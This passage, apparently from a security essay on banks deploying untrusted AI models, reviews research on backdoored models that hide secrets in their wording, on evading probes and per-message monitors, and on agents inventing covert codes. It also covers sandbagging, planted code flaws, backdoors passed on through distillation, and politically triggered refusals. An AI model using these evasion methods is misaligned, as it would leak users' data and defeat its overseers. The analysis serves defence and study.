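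Even the lower figures are a problem for a deployer. On new prompts, Llama still got 97 per cent of the individual bits right, and an attacker with 31 of 32 bits correct needs to try at most 32 alternatives to fix the one wrong bit. However, a key of four lower-case letters has only 456,976 possible values, so each answer leaked about 19 bits of information rather than 32.

The leak was also less accurate when the key wasn't in its usual place. When Meier and colleagues put it in the middle of a longer text, the share of correct bits fell from 96 to 71 per cent, though calling it a password instead of a key made little difference. For keys longer than the 32 bits used in training, the share fell to between 80 and 88 per cent. They expect more varied training to help with both problems. An attacker who knows what the target's documents usually look like could presumably prepare for them.

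Hiding messages in their wording made the models less capable. The fully retrained Llama scored 11 per cent lower than the original on two general benchmarks, but matched it on two others. On a benchmark of instructions with precise output requirements, Llama's score fell by up to 19 per cent and Ministral's by 55 per cent, probably because such instructions leave little choice of words. A buyer who compared the models with the originals would have noticed the decline. But many fine-tuned models lose some general ability, so the decline might not seem suspicious, and an attacker could train a model for a narrow task that has no standard benchmark.

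The paper also claims that its models can evade human detection, which is hard to reconcile with its own test results. Three annotators judged 200 individual answers, half of them from a compromised model, and their majority verdict was right 79 per cent of the time for Llama and 80 per cent for Ministral. When shown a clean and a compromised answer side by side, they identified the compromised one 91 per cent of the time for Llama and 86 per cent for Ministral. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent in both tests. Odd spellings and misplaced capital letters gave the compromised answers away. These appeared when the most natural token would have carried the wrong bit.

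The annotators knew that some answers came from a compromised model and had instructions to look for unusual words, while an employee skimming a helpful email has no such warning. But a deployer can give its testers the same instructions, and they only have to judge the model, not each reply. If a tester is right about four replies in five, and the errors are independent, the majority verdict on 21 replies is almost certain to be correct. This works only as long as the leak is this clumsy, because a model that hid fewer bits in each reply could write more naturally.

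Further training removed the leak. After about 1,500 ordinary examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96 to 65 per cent and the attacker could not recover any complete key. After 7,000 examples, the bits were no more accurate than guesses. Hubinger's sleeper agents, by contrast, kept their backdoors through much more safety training. A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents might remove such a leak without knowing it was there, though an attacker could try to make the next one more durable.

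### Looking for the leak inside the model

Two follow-up papers in 2026 examined whether a deployer could detect such a model without relying on clumsy wording. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (January 2026), Westphal, Navaie and Rosas tried the same scheme on similar models and recovered complete secrets only 17 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model and training method. They also found the original code trivial to break, so a suspicious deployer could have read the secrets as well as the attacker could. Their own version uses a secret key, is much harder for anyone but the attacker to read, and is usually more accurate.

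They argue that statistics on the output cannot reliably expose this kind of leak, because all fine-tuning, including the honest kind, changes a model's wording. They calculate, for example, that hiding ten bits in a token might shift the model's probabilities by as little as 0.04 bits of relative entropy. That example favors the attacker because it assumes that the token the code requires is always the model's second choice, which would seldom happen with a code that divides the vocabulary into 1,024 groups. But their broader point holds for slower leaks, which change the wording less.

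Westphal and colleagues had more success with the model's intermediate calculations. The tester puts invented secrets into prompts, records these calculations as the model answers, and trains a probe to predict each secret from the records. Every model retains some trace of what it has read, so the tester does the same with the clean model from which the suspect was made. In most of the leaking models, a probe built with knowledge of the code got 95 to 100 per cent of the bits right at the final layer, against about 60 per cent for the clean models. A probe that did not need the code also found a difference, but a smaller one.

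Like the audit of SilentCall's weights, this test needs a clean original for comparison. One exists if a third party tampered with the weights, but not if the developer compromised them from the start.

The follow-up in June, *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), begins with a financial institution that runs an open model on its own infrastructure so that no data can leave. The researchers made five leaking models with 8 to 14 billion parameters each. A simple linear probe and a small neural network together flagged all five, at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5 per cent of clean models.

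They then trained the models further to keep the secret readable in the text but hard for a linear probe to find inside the model. Afterwards, neither the linear probe nor the neural-network probe flagged any of the five models, even though the training had used only the linear one. The attacker still recovered 58 to 79 per cent of the secrets in full, more than before. The models' average benchmark scores were one to eight points lower than the originals'.

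The evading models seem to have worked by mixing the secret with incidental features of the prompt, such as its phrasing, so that neither was informative alone. Westphal and colleagues therefore wrote test prompts that all followed one sentence pattern and differed only in topic. With the phrasing held constant, both probes could again tell all five models from the clean ones. Writing prompts this way takes a tester almost no extra effort. The experiment did not test an attacker who expected such prompts and trained against them as well.

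### Codes that agents work out for themselves

In all of these experiments, somebody trained the code into the weights. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that two capable models can develop a code while they work, without any tampering. One model, the sender, saw a secret with four possible values and chose one of four accurate summaries of the same public report. That choice can carry two bits, exactly enough to identify the secret. The other model read the summary and guessed the secret. Both then learned only whether the guess was right.

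Dineen and colleagues tested nine combinations of models without giving them a code, and told the sender to keep the secret confidential. After 24 rounds, pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Six of the nine combinations did better than chance.

A second experiment was closer to real work. A security provider's agent knew which of four connections was malicious and wrote short updates for a customer's agent, which had to block one of them. A monitor read every update alongside the public report and was told to stop any that disclosed the finding or looked like a code. After 60 rounds, pairs of Sol agents blocked the right connection 98.8 per cent of the time, and the monitor had approved all the final updates. At that accuracy, each update carries just under two bits, so sending a 128-bit key would take about 70 updates.

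The monitor missed the hidden information because it judged each message by itself, while the meaning depended on what the sender and receiver had learned about each other's wording in earlier rounds. A fresh copy of the receiver that read the same updates without that history was right only 26 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between senders. GPT-5.6 Terra did nearly as well as Sol, another model in the family did no better than chance, and the monitor rejected nearly all of the final updates that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote.

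These games gave a reward only when the receiver guessed the secret, which is an unusual incentive. The attacker in the bank's case also already has a code and doesn't need to develop one. But the experiment is strong evidence against relying on a monitor that reads one message at a time, because the monitor in the experiment failed even though nobody had prepared the models to beat it.

### Rewording and templates

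A deployer can have another model reword each reply before it goes out, which should destroy a message hidden in the choice of words. Meier and colleagues note that each token the rewriter replaces still has an even chance of carrying the right bit, and that adding or moving a word misaligns every bit after it. But their models repeat the key throughout the answer, so the attacker needs only one stretch of 32 tokens that the rewriter left alone. They conclude that the rewording must be substantial.

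A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the rewriter replaces half of the tokens and leaves the rest in position. The attacker then reads a share e = 1/4 of the bits wrongly. The capacity of such a channel is

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

bits per token, which for e = 1/4 is 0.19. With an ideal error-correcting code, the 128-bit key would need about 680 tokens instead of 128, which is still only two or three replies. Real rewording also shifts words about, so it should do better than this, but light editing is clearly not enough.

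A rewriter that preserves the meaning of a reply also preserves any message hidden in that meaning. If ten true facts about a mortgage are worth mentioning, the choice of which three to give, and in what order, can carry more than nine bits however the sentences are worded. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) tested a similar method on the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer, hiding information in the pattern of reasoning steps instead of the words. Across four families of models, this information survived a strong rewriter more reliably than messages hidden in keywords did. A rewriter given the strategy blocked much of the channel, but a deployer would have to guess the strategy first.

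Agents that are still learning from each other can also adapt to a rewriter that rewords their updates. When Dineen and colleagues reworded the final updates of their Sol pairs, accuracy fell from 98.8 to 45 per cent. But when a rewriter changed every update from the start in three new games, all three pairs still learned to communicate.

Rewording is still useful where the text allows it, because it defeats the only kind of leak that anyone has so far trained into weights and measured in detail. The rewriter should run on weights from a different source and see only the draft, not the confidential material behind it. Then even a compromised rewriter has no secrets of its own to add. It can still introduce mistakes, which matter more in a loan agreement than in a note about opening hours.

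Fixed templates give a firmer guarantee, because the deployer can count the possible outputs, including every option for the blanks that the model fills in. A free choice among 64 appointment slots adds six bits, and a "further details" box lets the model write free text again. The tooling can instead fill in names, dates and amounts from the bank's records, so that the model chooses only the template. With sixteen templates and a standard length and delay, each reply then carries at most four bits, but this makes the replies less useful.

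Limiting the number of replies also limits the total that can leak. If each customer can get at most five templated replies a day, one customer can learn at most 20 bits a day. That is slow enough to protect a 128-bit key that the bank replaces every week, since the key would take seven days to leak. The limit would not protect an account number, which would leak in two days, or stop an attacker with several accounts from learning more.

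### Re-running the model

A different defence checks that the software running the model has not interfered with its output. Developers of proprietary models worry that someone who breaks into their servers could smuggle out the weights, a little at a time, in the answers to ordinary customers. Rinberg and colleagues propose inference verification, which regenerates a sample of those answers on a trusted machine.

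The randomness in a model's output comes from a number called a seed, so the same weights, prompt and seed should produce the same tokens. The main server logs the prompt, the seed and the answer. The trusted server later takes a sample of the answers and works out which token should have appeared at each position. It can check all the positions in an answer in one pass, which takes much less compute than generating the answer again. The main server must not be able to predict which answers will be in the sample.

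The match is never perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. In the paper's experiments, this left more than one possible token at about 2 per cent of positions. An intruder can hide information only at those positions, by choosing among the tokens that the trusted server would accept. As with the bank's replies, a position where the server would accept N tokens carries at most log₂ N bits.

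For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5 per cent of the original amount, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. A theft that would have taken a day would then take more than 200 days. Their calculation assumes the intruder has no other channel, such as timing.

The earlier work left open how to combine weak evidence from many answers. A follow-up from October 2026, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr), addresses this with a running score that rises when mismatches are more frequent, or harder to explain by rounding, than they were in a trusted period. The score triggers an alarm at a threshold chosen to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 per cent, however long monitoring continues. That guarantee holds only while the prompts and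 equipment stay much as they were in the trusted period.

Tests of the monitor covered four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. When the intruder did not know the seed, the monitor detected every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no alarms on honest streams. The earlier method, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, missed all of these attacks and raised an alarm on every honest stream.

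An intruder who knew the seed could stay within the range of ordinary rounding errors, and detection was then much less consistent. The monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model but never caught a slightly faster leak of 0.030 bits per token from another. Answers in the second case averaged about 280 tokens, so each carried about eight and a half bits. At 10,000 answers a day, leaking a gigabyte would take more than 250 years, but leaking a 128-bit key would take only about 15 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such rates would slow the theft of a model's weights but would not protect small secrets.

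For a bank running downloaded weights, verification guards against an intruder on its own server. This is useful, but the strong claim already assumes that the server is secure and the weights are compromised. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme does not defend against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, and the same reasoning applies to a model trained to reveal a customer's account number. The trusted server runs the same weights on the same prompt with the same seed, so it produces the same reply, including the hidden message, and the comparison shows no discrepancy.

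## Sabotage of the work the model is asked to do

A compromised model can do harm through the work it delivers, without sending a hidden message. Suppose the bank asks its programming assistant for a page where customers can reset their passwords. The assistant runs on a machine with no network connection and no credentials, and it makes only the tool calls the task needs. The page it delivers works, but an outsider can guess the reset links. An engineer copies the code out of the tooling and installs it on the bank's public website, where it runs with access to the customer database, even though the model never had that access.

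Sabotage means deliberately doing delegated work badly, or planting flaws in it, while appearing to do it well. Limiting how much information an output can carry does little to prevent it, since even a one-word decision on a bank loan application can be wrong. The attacker also doesn't have to receive anything from the model. They can look for a flaw in a public website from outside, and if they only want the bank to make bad loans, the model's wrong decisions are enough.

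### Integrity as against secrecy

The Bell–LaPadula rules, developed at MITRE for military computers, protect only secrecy, which concerns who may learn a piece of information. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also of MITRE, proposed a counterpart for integrity, which concerns whether data and programs are as they should be. His paper *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* uses "sabotage" for any improper modification of a system. This includes indirect sabotage, in which a sound program uses data or code that a malicious one produced. Biba compared direct sabotage to a knife attack and indirect sabotage to poison hidden in food.

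Biba's best-known rules are called the strict integrity policy. Every program and file has an integrity level, i, which reflects how far people can rely on it. A program p may read a file f only if i(p) ≤ i(f), and may write to a file g only if i(g) ≤ i(p). Together these give i(g) ≤ i(p) ≤ i(f), so information can stay at its level or move down, but not up. This reverses the Bell–LaPadula policy.

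Untrusted weights belong at the lowest level, and so does everything the model writes, so under the strict policy the bank's payment system could never use the model's code. If the bank wants to use the code, someone has to raise its level, and the protection is then only as good as the checks they made before raising it.

Biba also described a looser "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read less reliable data but drops to that data's level when it does. This would at least accurately record which programs had read less reliable data. A bank that applied the policy for a year or two of AI-assisted programming would probably find most of its software at the lowest level.

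Purdue University's *Access Control*, a set of lecture notes on Biba's model, explains why the two problems are so different. A program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can introduce bad information without reading anything. Secrecy rules can therefore work even if nobody trusts the program, whereas integrity requires some trust in whoever produces the information. Biba's rules assumed that somebody had already established that each program behaved properly, and he left malicious or faulty programs to the field of program verification. Nobody can yet verify the weights of a large model in this way, so the bank has to check the model's work instead.

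### Flaws, poor effort and slanted advice

A planted flaw is a defect the model adds to its work, such as a missing permission check in a program or a wrong cell reference in a spreadsheet. It gives an attacker something specific to exploit later. It also stays in the finished work, where a careful enough examiner could find it.

Withheld effort, which researchers often call sandbagging, is harder to examine because the only sign of it is missing work. If the bank asks a model to look for security holes in its software and the model reports seven of the ten it recognised, the report contains no false statement. A tester can measure this only if they know the right answer in advance. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a study of programming models by the American defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, used such a test, with ten security flaws planted in an application of about 700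 lines.

Booz Allen's technical appendix also records what may be a case of withheld effort. When asked for air-defence software, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule in its reasoning against helping with military systems, but wrote the code anyway. The program referred to six software packages that did not exist, and it drew more warnings from a security scanner than the model's code in any other test on a provocative subject. This is weak evidence, because it is only one program and models also invent packages when the subject is innocuous.

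An assistant can slant its advice without introducing a defect or leaving a gap. When comparing two suppliers, for example, it can favour one by describing the other's faults at greater length. If the suppliers are equally good, an honest adviser should choose each about half the time. A bank would need roughly 190 such decisions to have a good chance of noticing that the assistant chose one supplier 60 per cent of the time, which would take about 16 years at a dozen decisions a year.

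Testing is much faster, because the bank runs the model and can give it the same two bids thousands of times with the names swapped. Any consistent preference for a name would show up within a day. But as with any backdoor, the test has to include the trigger, which might involve the size of the contract as well as the name.

### Outputs that change another model

Organisations often train a smaller or more specialised "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", a practice called distillation. The student may later run with permissions that its teacher never had. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student on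 the lists, and the student came to prefer owls too. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that filtering out examples by their meaning is therefore not enough to keep malicious traits from spreading.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a backdoor would pass from teacher to student in the same way as a love of owls, which is harmless and can be produced by a one-line instruction. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on about 90,000 lists of numbers from each teacher. The lists contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the others. The teachers had done so on 95.5 per cent, so the backdoor was much weaker in the students, but the behaviour had passed to them along with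 its trigger.

In another of their experiments, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that a player could win only by cheating. Students trained on its lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the same model without that training. Students of an ordinary teacher showed no such rise.

In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next token, which contain much more information than the finished text. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text, they needed 4.5 million lists to transfer the French backdoor, and the rate peaked at 17 per cent before falling to 8.5 per cent by the end of training. A customer of a hosted service usually has only the text or a few of the probabilities, but a self-hosting deployer has them all and can train a student in the way that transfers more.

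The effect is fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training and 12.9 per cent when it had none, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model. Dubiński and colleagues also trained all their students with LoRA, so their results do not contradict the finding that the effect depends on it.

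Most experiments have also found that transfer requires teacher and student to derive from the same original model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student from a different model family on the answers of a teacher that was good at counting letters, and the student learned nothing about counting. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two families. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a modified attack that works between different models and survived all 11 data-cleaning defences tested.

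*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect traits that a student model inherits from its teacher. The method trains the student on several different sets of the teacher's output and looks for what stays the same in its weight changes, since skills vary with the data but the inherited trait does not. It recovered animal preferences without being told what to look for, and could then suppress them with almost no loss of performance. Animal preferences are an easy case, and a backdoor may be harder to detect.

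A bank that wants to train a new model on a suspect model's output would do best to start from an unrelated model and retrain all of its weights. It should then test the new model as if it had downloaded that model too.

### The Booz Allen study

In May 2026 Booz Allen compared five programming models, four Chinese and one American, to find out whether the security of their code depended on who the user appeared to be. Of the eight tasks, four were to write new programs, such as a payment page or an admin console, three were to add to existing programs, and one was to find planted flaws.

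The researchers varied the instructions that came before each task. In 27 conditions, they added a phrase to a standard sentence, so that the model was generating code "for a United States federal agency", for example, or for a local restaurant. In other tests, they used one of five longer personas. They repeated key tests up to 15 times and ran some prompts in Mandarin, though the published findings cover only English. They scored 1,016 of the 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, and Booz Allen attributes the unscored runs to refusals.

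| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusals of US government tasks sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | no change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (American) | −18% | 2% |

The result for Qwen3-Coder is striking, and it fits Hirundo's later finding that the same model wrote weaker code for an American defence contractor. The other results are much less clear. An increase of 5 per cent could easily be noise, and Booz Allen gives no margin of error for any of the changes. If the scored programs were spread evenly, each model had about 200, divided among many tasks and conditions. The models also do not divide neatly by country. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability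 score, below the American model's.

It is also uncertain how far the study applies to weights on the deployer's own machine. The report says its researchers accessed models both through online services and by hosting them locally. But according to Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, a Booz Allen representative said the team had used the Chinese models online, not locally. An online service may add its own instructions or filters, so a difference in the code may not come from the weights. Lennart Heim, a researcher, told Fox News that models accessed this way may be more prone to bias.

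The personas differed in more than nationality. The neutral one was a senior software engineer with a project to build. The American one worked on classified systems for a defence contractor, had to meet named security standards and took pride in "hardened, production-grade code". If the two produced different code, the cause could be the country, the secrecy, the talk of security or the length of the prompt. The changes in the table seem to come from the shorter prompts, which make a cleaner comparison, but adding "a United States federal agency" still introduces both a government and a country. Another country's government would have been a better control. The appendix lists a prompt for a Chinese government agency but doesn't report how it changed the results.

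Some of the appendix's claims are hard to reconcile with its figures. For instance, according to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China-related tasks "in all cases", but in its chart DeepSeek refused 8 per cent of them.

Booz Allen found no models inserting backdoors into code, and acknowledges it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. The company sells AI evaluation and government technology services, so it has a commercial interest in the concern it raises. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat them.

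Outside experts disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that its stronger claims lacked support and that real government programmers would be unlikely to announce themselves to the model in this way. Heim thought the study credible but found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these particular triggers. He suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training the models to follow the Communist Party's line. He also said a model could learn whose code it was working on without being told, because programming agents read existing codebases, and the licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it.

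### Earlier and contrary results

The American security company CrowdStrike had reported something similar six months earlier in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers ran the original DeepSeek-R1 weights directly, which avoids the uncertainty about online services. They gave the model 50 programming tasks under 121 configurations of its standing instructions and ran each combination five times. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person had also scored, the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

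DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable 19 per cent of the time when the instructions made no political or organisational reference, and 27.2 per cent of the time when they mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though it is nearer 43. Each configuration had 250 answers, and a gap that large between two such sets would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. With 120 configurations to compare against the baseline, at least one gap that large would be unsurprising even if the instructions had no effect.

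The better evidence is that references to Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. CrowdStrike also tested the phrase "based in the USA", but its article does not list it among the phrases that made a difference. This would suggest that the model reacts more to politically sensitive subjects than to American customers.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases it worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning before declining. Since no outside filter was present, the refusals must have come from the weights. CrowdStrike still thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote.

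*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, July 2026) is evidence against these findings. It tested seven models by requesting programs in neutral terms and again in the language of eight critical sectors, including defence, government, finance and nuclear power. Six of the models produced code that could be analysed. Two automatic scanners flagged 14.0 per cent of the neutral programs and 11.4 per cent of the sector ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and no individual sector differed significantly from the neutral prompts. Programs for two ordinary subjects, online shopping and education, were flagged at almost the same rate as those for the critical sectors, at 10.5 per cent.

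This is decent evidence that mentioning a sensitive industry does not generally make a model's code much worse. It is weaker evidence against the earlier findings, because the prompts never mentioned a country or a political subject. The models included DeepSeek R1 and a general-purpose Qwen model but not Qwen3-Coder, and DeepSeek R1 produced code for only 43 per cent of its prompts.

The test was also fairly insensitive. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran estimate that they could have detected a shift of about nine percentage points in a single sector, but on their measure of effect size that figure applies to a fall, and a rise would have had to be about 13 points. One of the nine tasks produced flagged code every time under neutral prompts, so no sector could have raised the rate for that task. The scanners flagged nothing in six other tasks, but when the two researchers read 90 of those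 programs, they found real flaws in 24.

No close replication of Booz Allen's or CrowdStrike's test has settled the matter. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested two American models and varied users' demographic details instead of their employers. In 16,117 answers from one of the models, a scanner found 916 issues, most of them minor. There were between 34 and 71 issues per persona and 48 for the neutral prompt, and the researchers saw no systematic pattern. Their figures show that the number of flaws can differ twofold between two personas even when nobody suspects a political cause.

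Small accidental changes to a prompt can also affect the security of the code a model writes. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested this with random changes on models including a version of Qwen3-Coder. Any study of personas therefore needs a control for the effect of changing the prompt at all. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both had roughly this kind of control, using innocent customers such as a football fan club.

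### Telling malice from error

Ordinary programming models leave so many flaws in their code that deliberate ones would be easy to overlook. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave seven widely used models 500 security-sensitive programming tasks each and found at least one vulnerability in 55.8 per cent of the programs. The best model's rate was 48.4 per cent. They chose tasks where mistakes are likely and used a detection tool that their own company makes, so the rate for everyday work may be lower. But *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested routine automation scripts from three platforms, of the sort a non-expert might request, and found vulnerabilities in every script.

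A saboteur can plant the same flaws that occur by accident. If a program fails to check who is logged in, the code doesn't show whether the model left the check out deliberately. A single flaw therefore proves very little, and the bank has to compare how often flaws appear under different conditions.

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's programs are normally flawed, and the bank wants to know whether the figure rises to 15 per cent when the customer is American. It wants at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of tasks it needs in each condition is about

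n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, n is about 680, so the whole test takes 1,360 tasks. That is more than Booz Allen scored for all five models together.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger needs many more samples. Suppose the bank has 20 candidate triggers, such as countries, customers and dates. If it tested each at the usual 5 per cent level, it could expect one false alarm even from a clean model. A stricter threshold makes this unlikely but raises the sample size to about 1,300 for each of 21 conditions, counting the neutral one.

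| What the bank is trying to detect | Tasks per condition | Tasks in all |
|---|---|---|
| A rise from 10% to 15%, one suspected trigger | 680 | 1,360 |
| The same, but the scanner misses half of all flaws | 1,470 | 2,940 |
| The same rise with a reliable scanner, 20 suspected triggers | 1,300 | 27,300 |
| A rise from 10% to 11%, one suspected trigger | 14,700 | 29,400 |

A bank that runs its own model can afford to generate 27,300 programs, but judging them accurately is much harder. The tasks should also vary, because running eight tasks thousands of times would show very precisely how the model handles those eight, but perhaps little about how it does the rest of its work.

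As with Hirundo's result, a significant difference would not show that anyone intended it, but the pattern of flaws can help determine whether someone did. If the same exploitable mistake appeared in many of one customer's programs and hardly ever in anyone else's, an accident would be a poor explanation. A general decline in quality, like the one CrowdStrike describes, fits an accident better. In either case, the bank should stop using the model for that customer's code.

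If the model sabotages only the one program that matters most, there is no rate to measure, and everything depends on checking that program.

### How far different kinds of work can be checked

Some work can be checked completely, no matter who produced it. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a small program, the proof checker, can verify. If the checker is sound, it will reject any false proof from a hostile model, though the model can still fail to produce a proof at all. The bank needs to trust only the checker and the statement to be proved, which still needs care because a correct proof of the wrong claim is useless to the bank. Some everyday work is nearly as easy to check. If a model sorts a list of payments, ordinary software can confirm that the result is in order and contains the same payments.

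The same approach can settle particular questions about code. Suppose a program reserves memory for n numbers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2³², so if n is 2³⁰ + 1, the program reserves 4 bytes instead of more than four billion. Blain and Noiseux used the Z3 solver to search for such values. Finding one proves that the flaw exists. If the solver proves that none exist, the calculation cannot overflow on any input, which ordinary testing could not show.

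Even this kind of proof depends on its assumptions. On a 64-bit system the same calculation would often not overflow, so some of the flaws that Blain and Noiseux proved might be harmless there. The proof also covers only the property someone chose to check, so a program proved free of overflows could still send every password reset to the wrong person.

Most organisations rely on tests and scanners instead, which check much less. In SecDrift, 95.7 per cent of the 184 neutral programs that the researchers ran passed a test of whether they worked, although scanners had flagged 14 per cent of all the neutral programs as insecure. Such a test shows that a feature works for its intended users but reveals little about what an intruder could do with it. Scanners look for known patterns of bad code. On a smaller set of 250 programs, Blain and Noiseux found that six standard tools together missed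 88 of 90 flaws that Z3 had proved, mostly because the tools do not analyse this kind of arithmetic. Booz Allen also writes that the flaws it found got past standard scanners and code review and appeared only in security testing.

Asking the model to check its own code helps if the model isn't compromised. Blain and Noiseux gave models 89 programs the models had written, all with proven flaws, and the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. But a compromised model that planted a flaw can also approve it in review, so the bank can't rely on self-review if it suspects the weights are compromised.

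Summaries and translations can in principle be checked against the original. If a model summarises a 200-page contract for a bank and leaves out a penalty clause, anyone who reads the contract will find the clause. But the bank asked for a summary to avoid reading the contract. It can check a sample of summaries thoroughly, which catches a model that is often careless but probably not one that drops a clause from a single contract.

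Advice is the hardest to check, because usually nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. If the model recommends that a bank lend to a company, the bank can verify the figures the model quotes, but how much weight each figure deserves is a matter of judgment. The loan may take years to go bad, and its outcome is weak evidence about the advice, since sound loans sometimes fail and foolish ones are sometimes repaid. The bank would already have lent the money by the time it had enough results to suspect the advice.

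## Whether human reviewers catch what the checks miss

Tests and scanners miss some flawed code, and no software can determine whether a lending recommendation is sound. In both cases the bank relies on an employee to review the model's work before it takes effect. Premise 4 is that these reviewers catch what the automatic checks miss.

To catch a planted flaw, a reviewer must see the part of the work that contains it, have time to examine that part, notice what is wrong, and keep to that judgment even if the model's explanation contradicts it. The catch rate, r, is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones. If each chance is 90 per cent, r is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. In experiments, the chance of noticing a flaw has often been far below 90 per cent.

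### What the reviewer gets to see

A reviewer who reads only the model's replies sees little evidence of misbehavior. SilentCall's backdoored models, for instance, almost never mentioned their uploads. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that a human check is "only as strong as the layer it can observe", so the reviewer also needs a record of what the agent did.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found that people have a hard time using such records. They had twelve employees of a large technology company supervise a web-browsing agent on three everyday tasks. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the saving from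 annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A bank can avoid this problem by having the tooling record each call and its result, so that the reviewer doesn't depend on the model's description.

The researchers later built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve people, participants found errors faster with the display, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

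Reviewers often see even less when an agent asks permission to act. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people can't. Approving a command that runs a script also approves everything in the script, which the prompt usually doesn't show.

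Frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people say yes out of habit or turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough, and some incidents involved both problems. These are all reports of failures, so they don't show how often a prompt prevented one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than confidence in the agent.

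Asking users for approval less often is the obvious remedy, but the deployer then has to choose well what to ask about. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated ten-task sessions, assuming that each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. When the tooling asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31 per cent of sessions. Actions the tooling no longer asked about accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The result depends on invented fatigue figures, but fewer prompts plausibly help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter.

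The wording of an approval request matters too, because the model usually writes the description of the proposed action and can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends showing the tooling's own warning before the model's description. The tooling should also never answer a request automatically, however long the person takes.

### How much time the reviewer has

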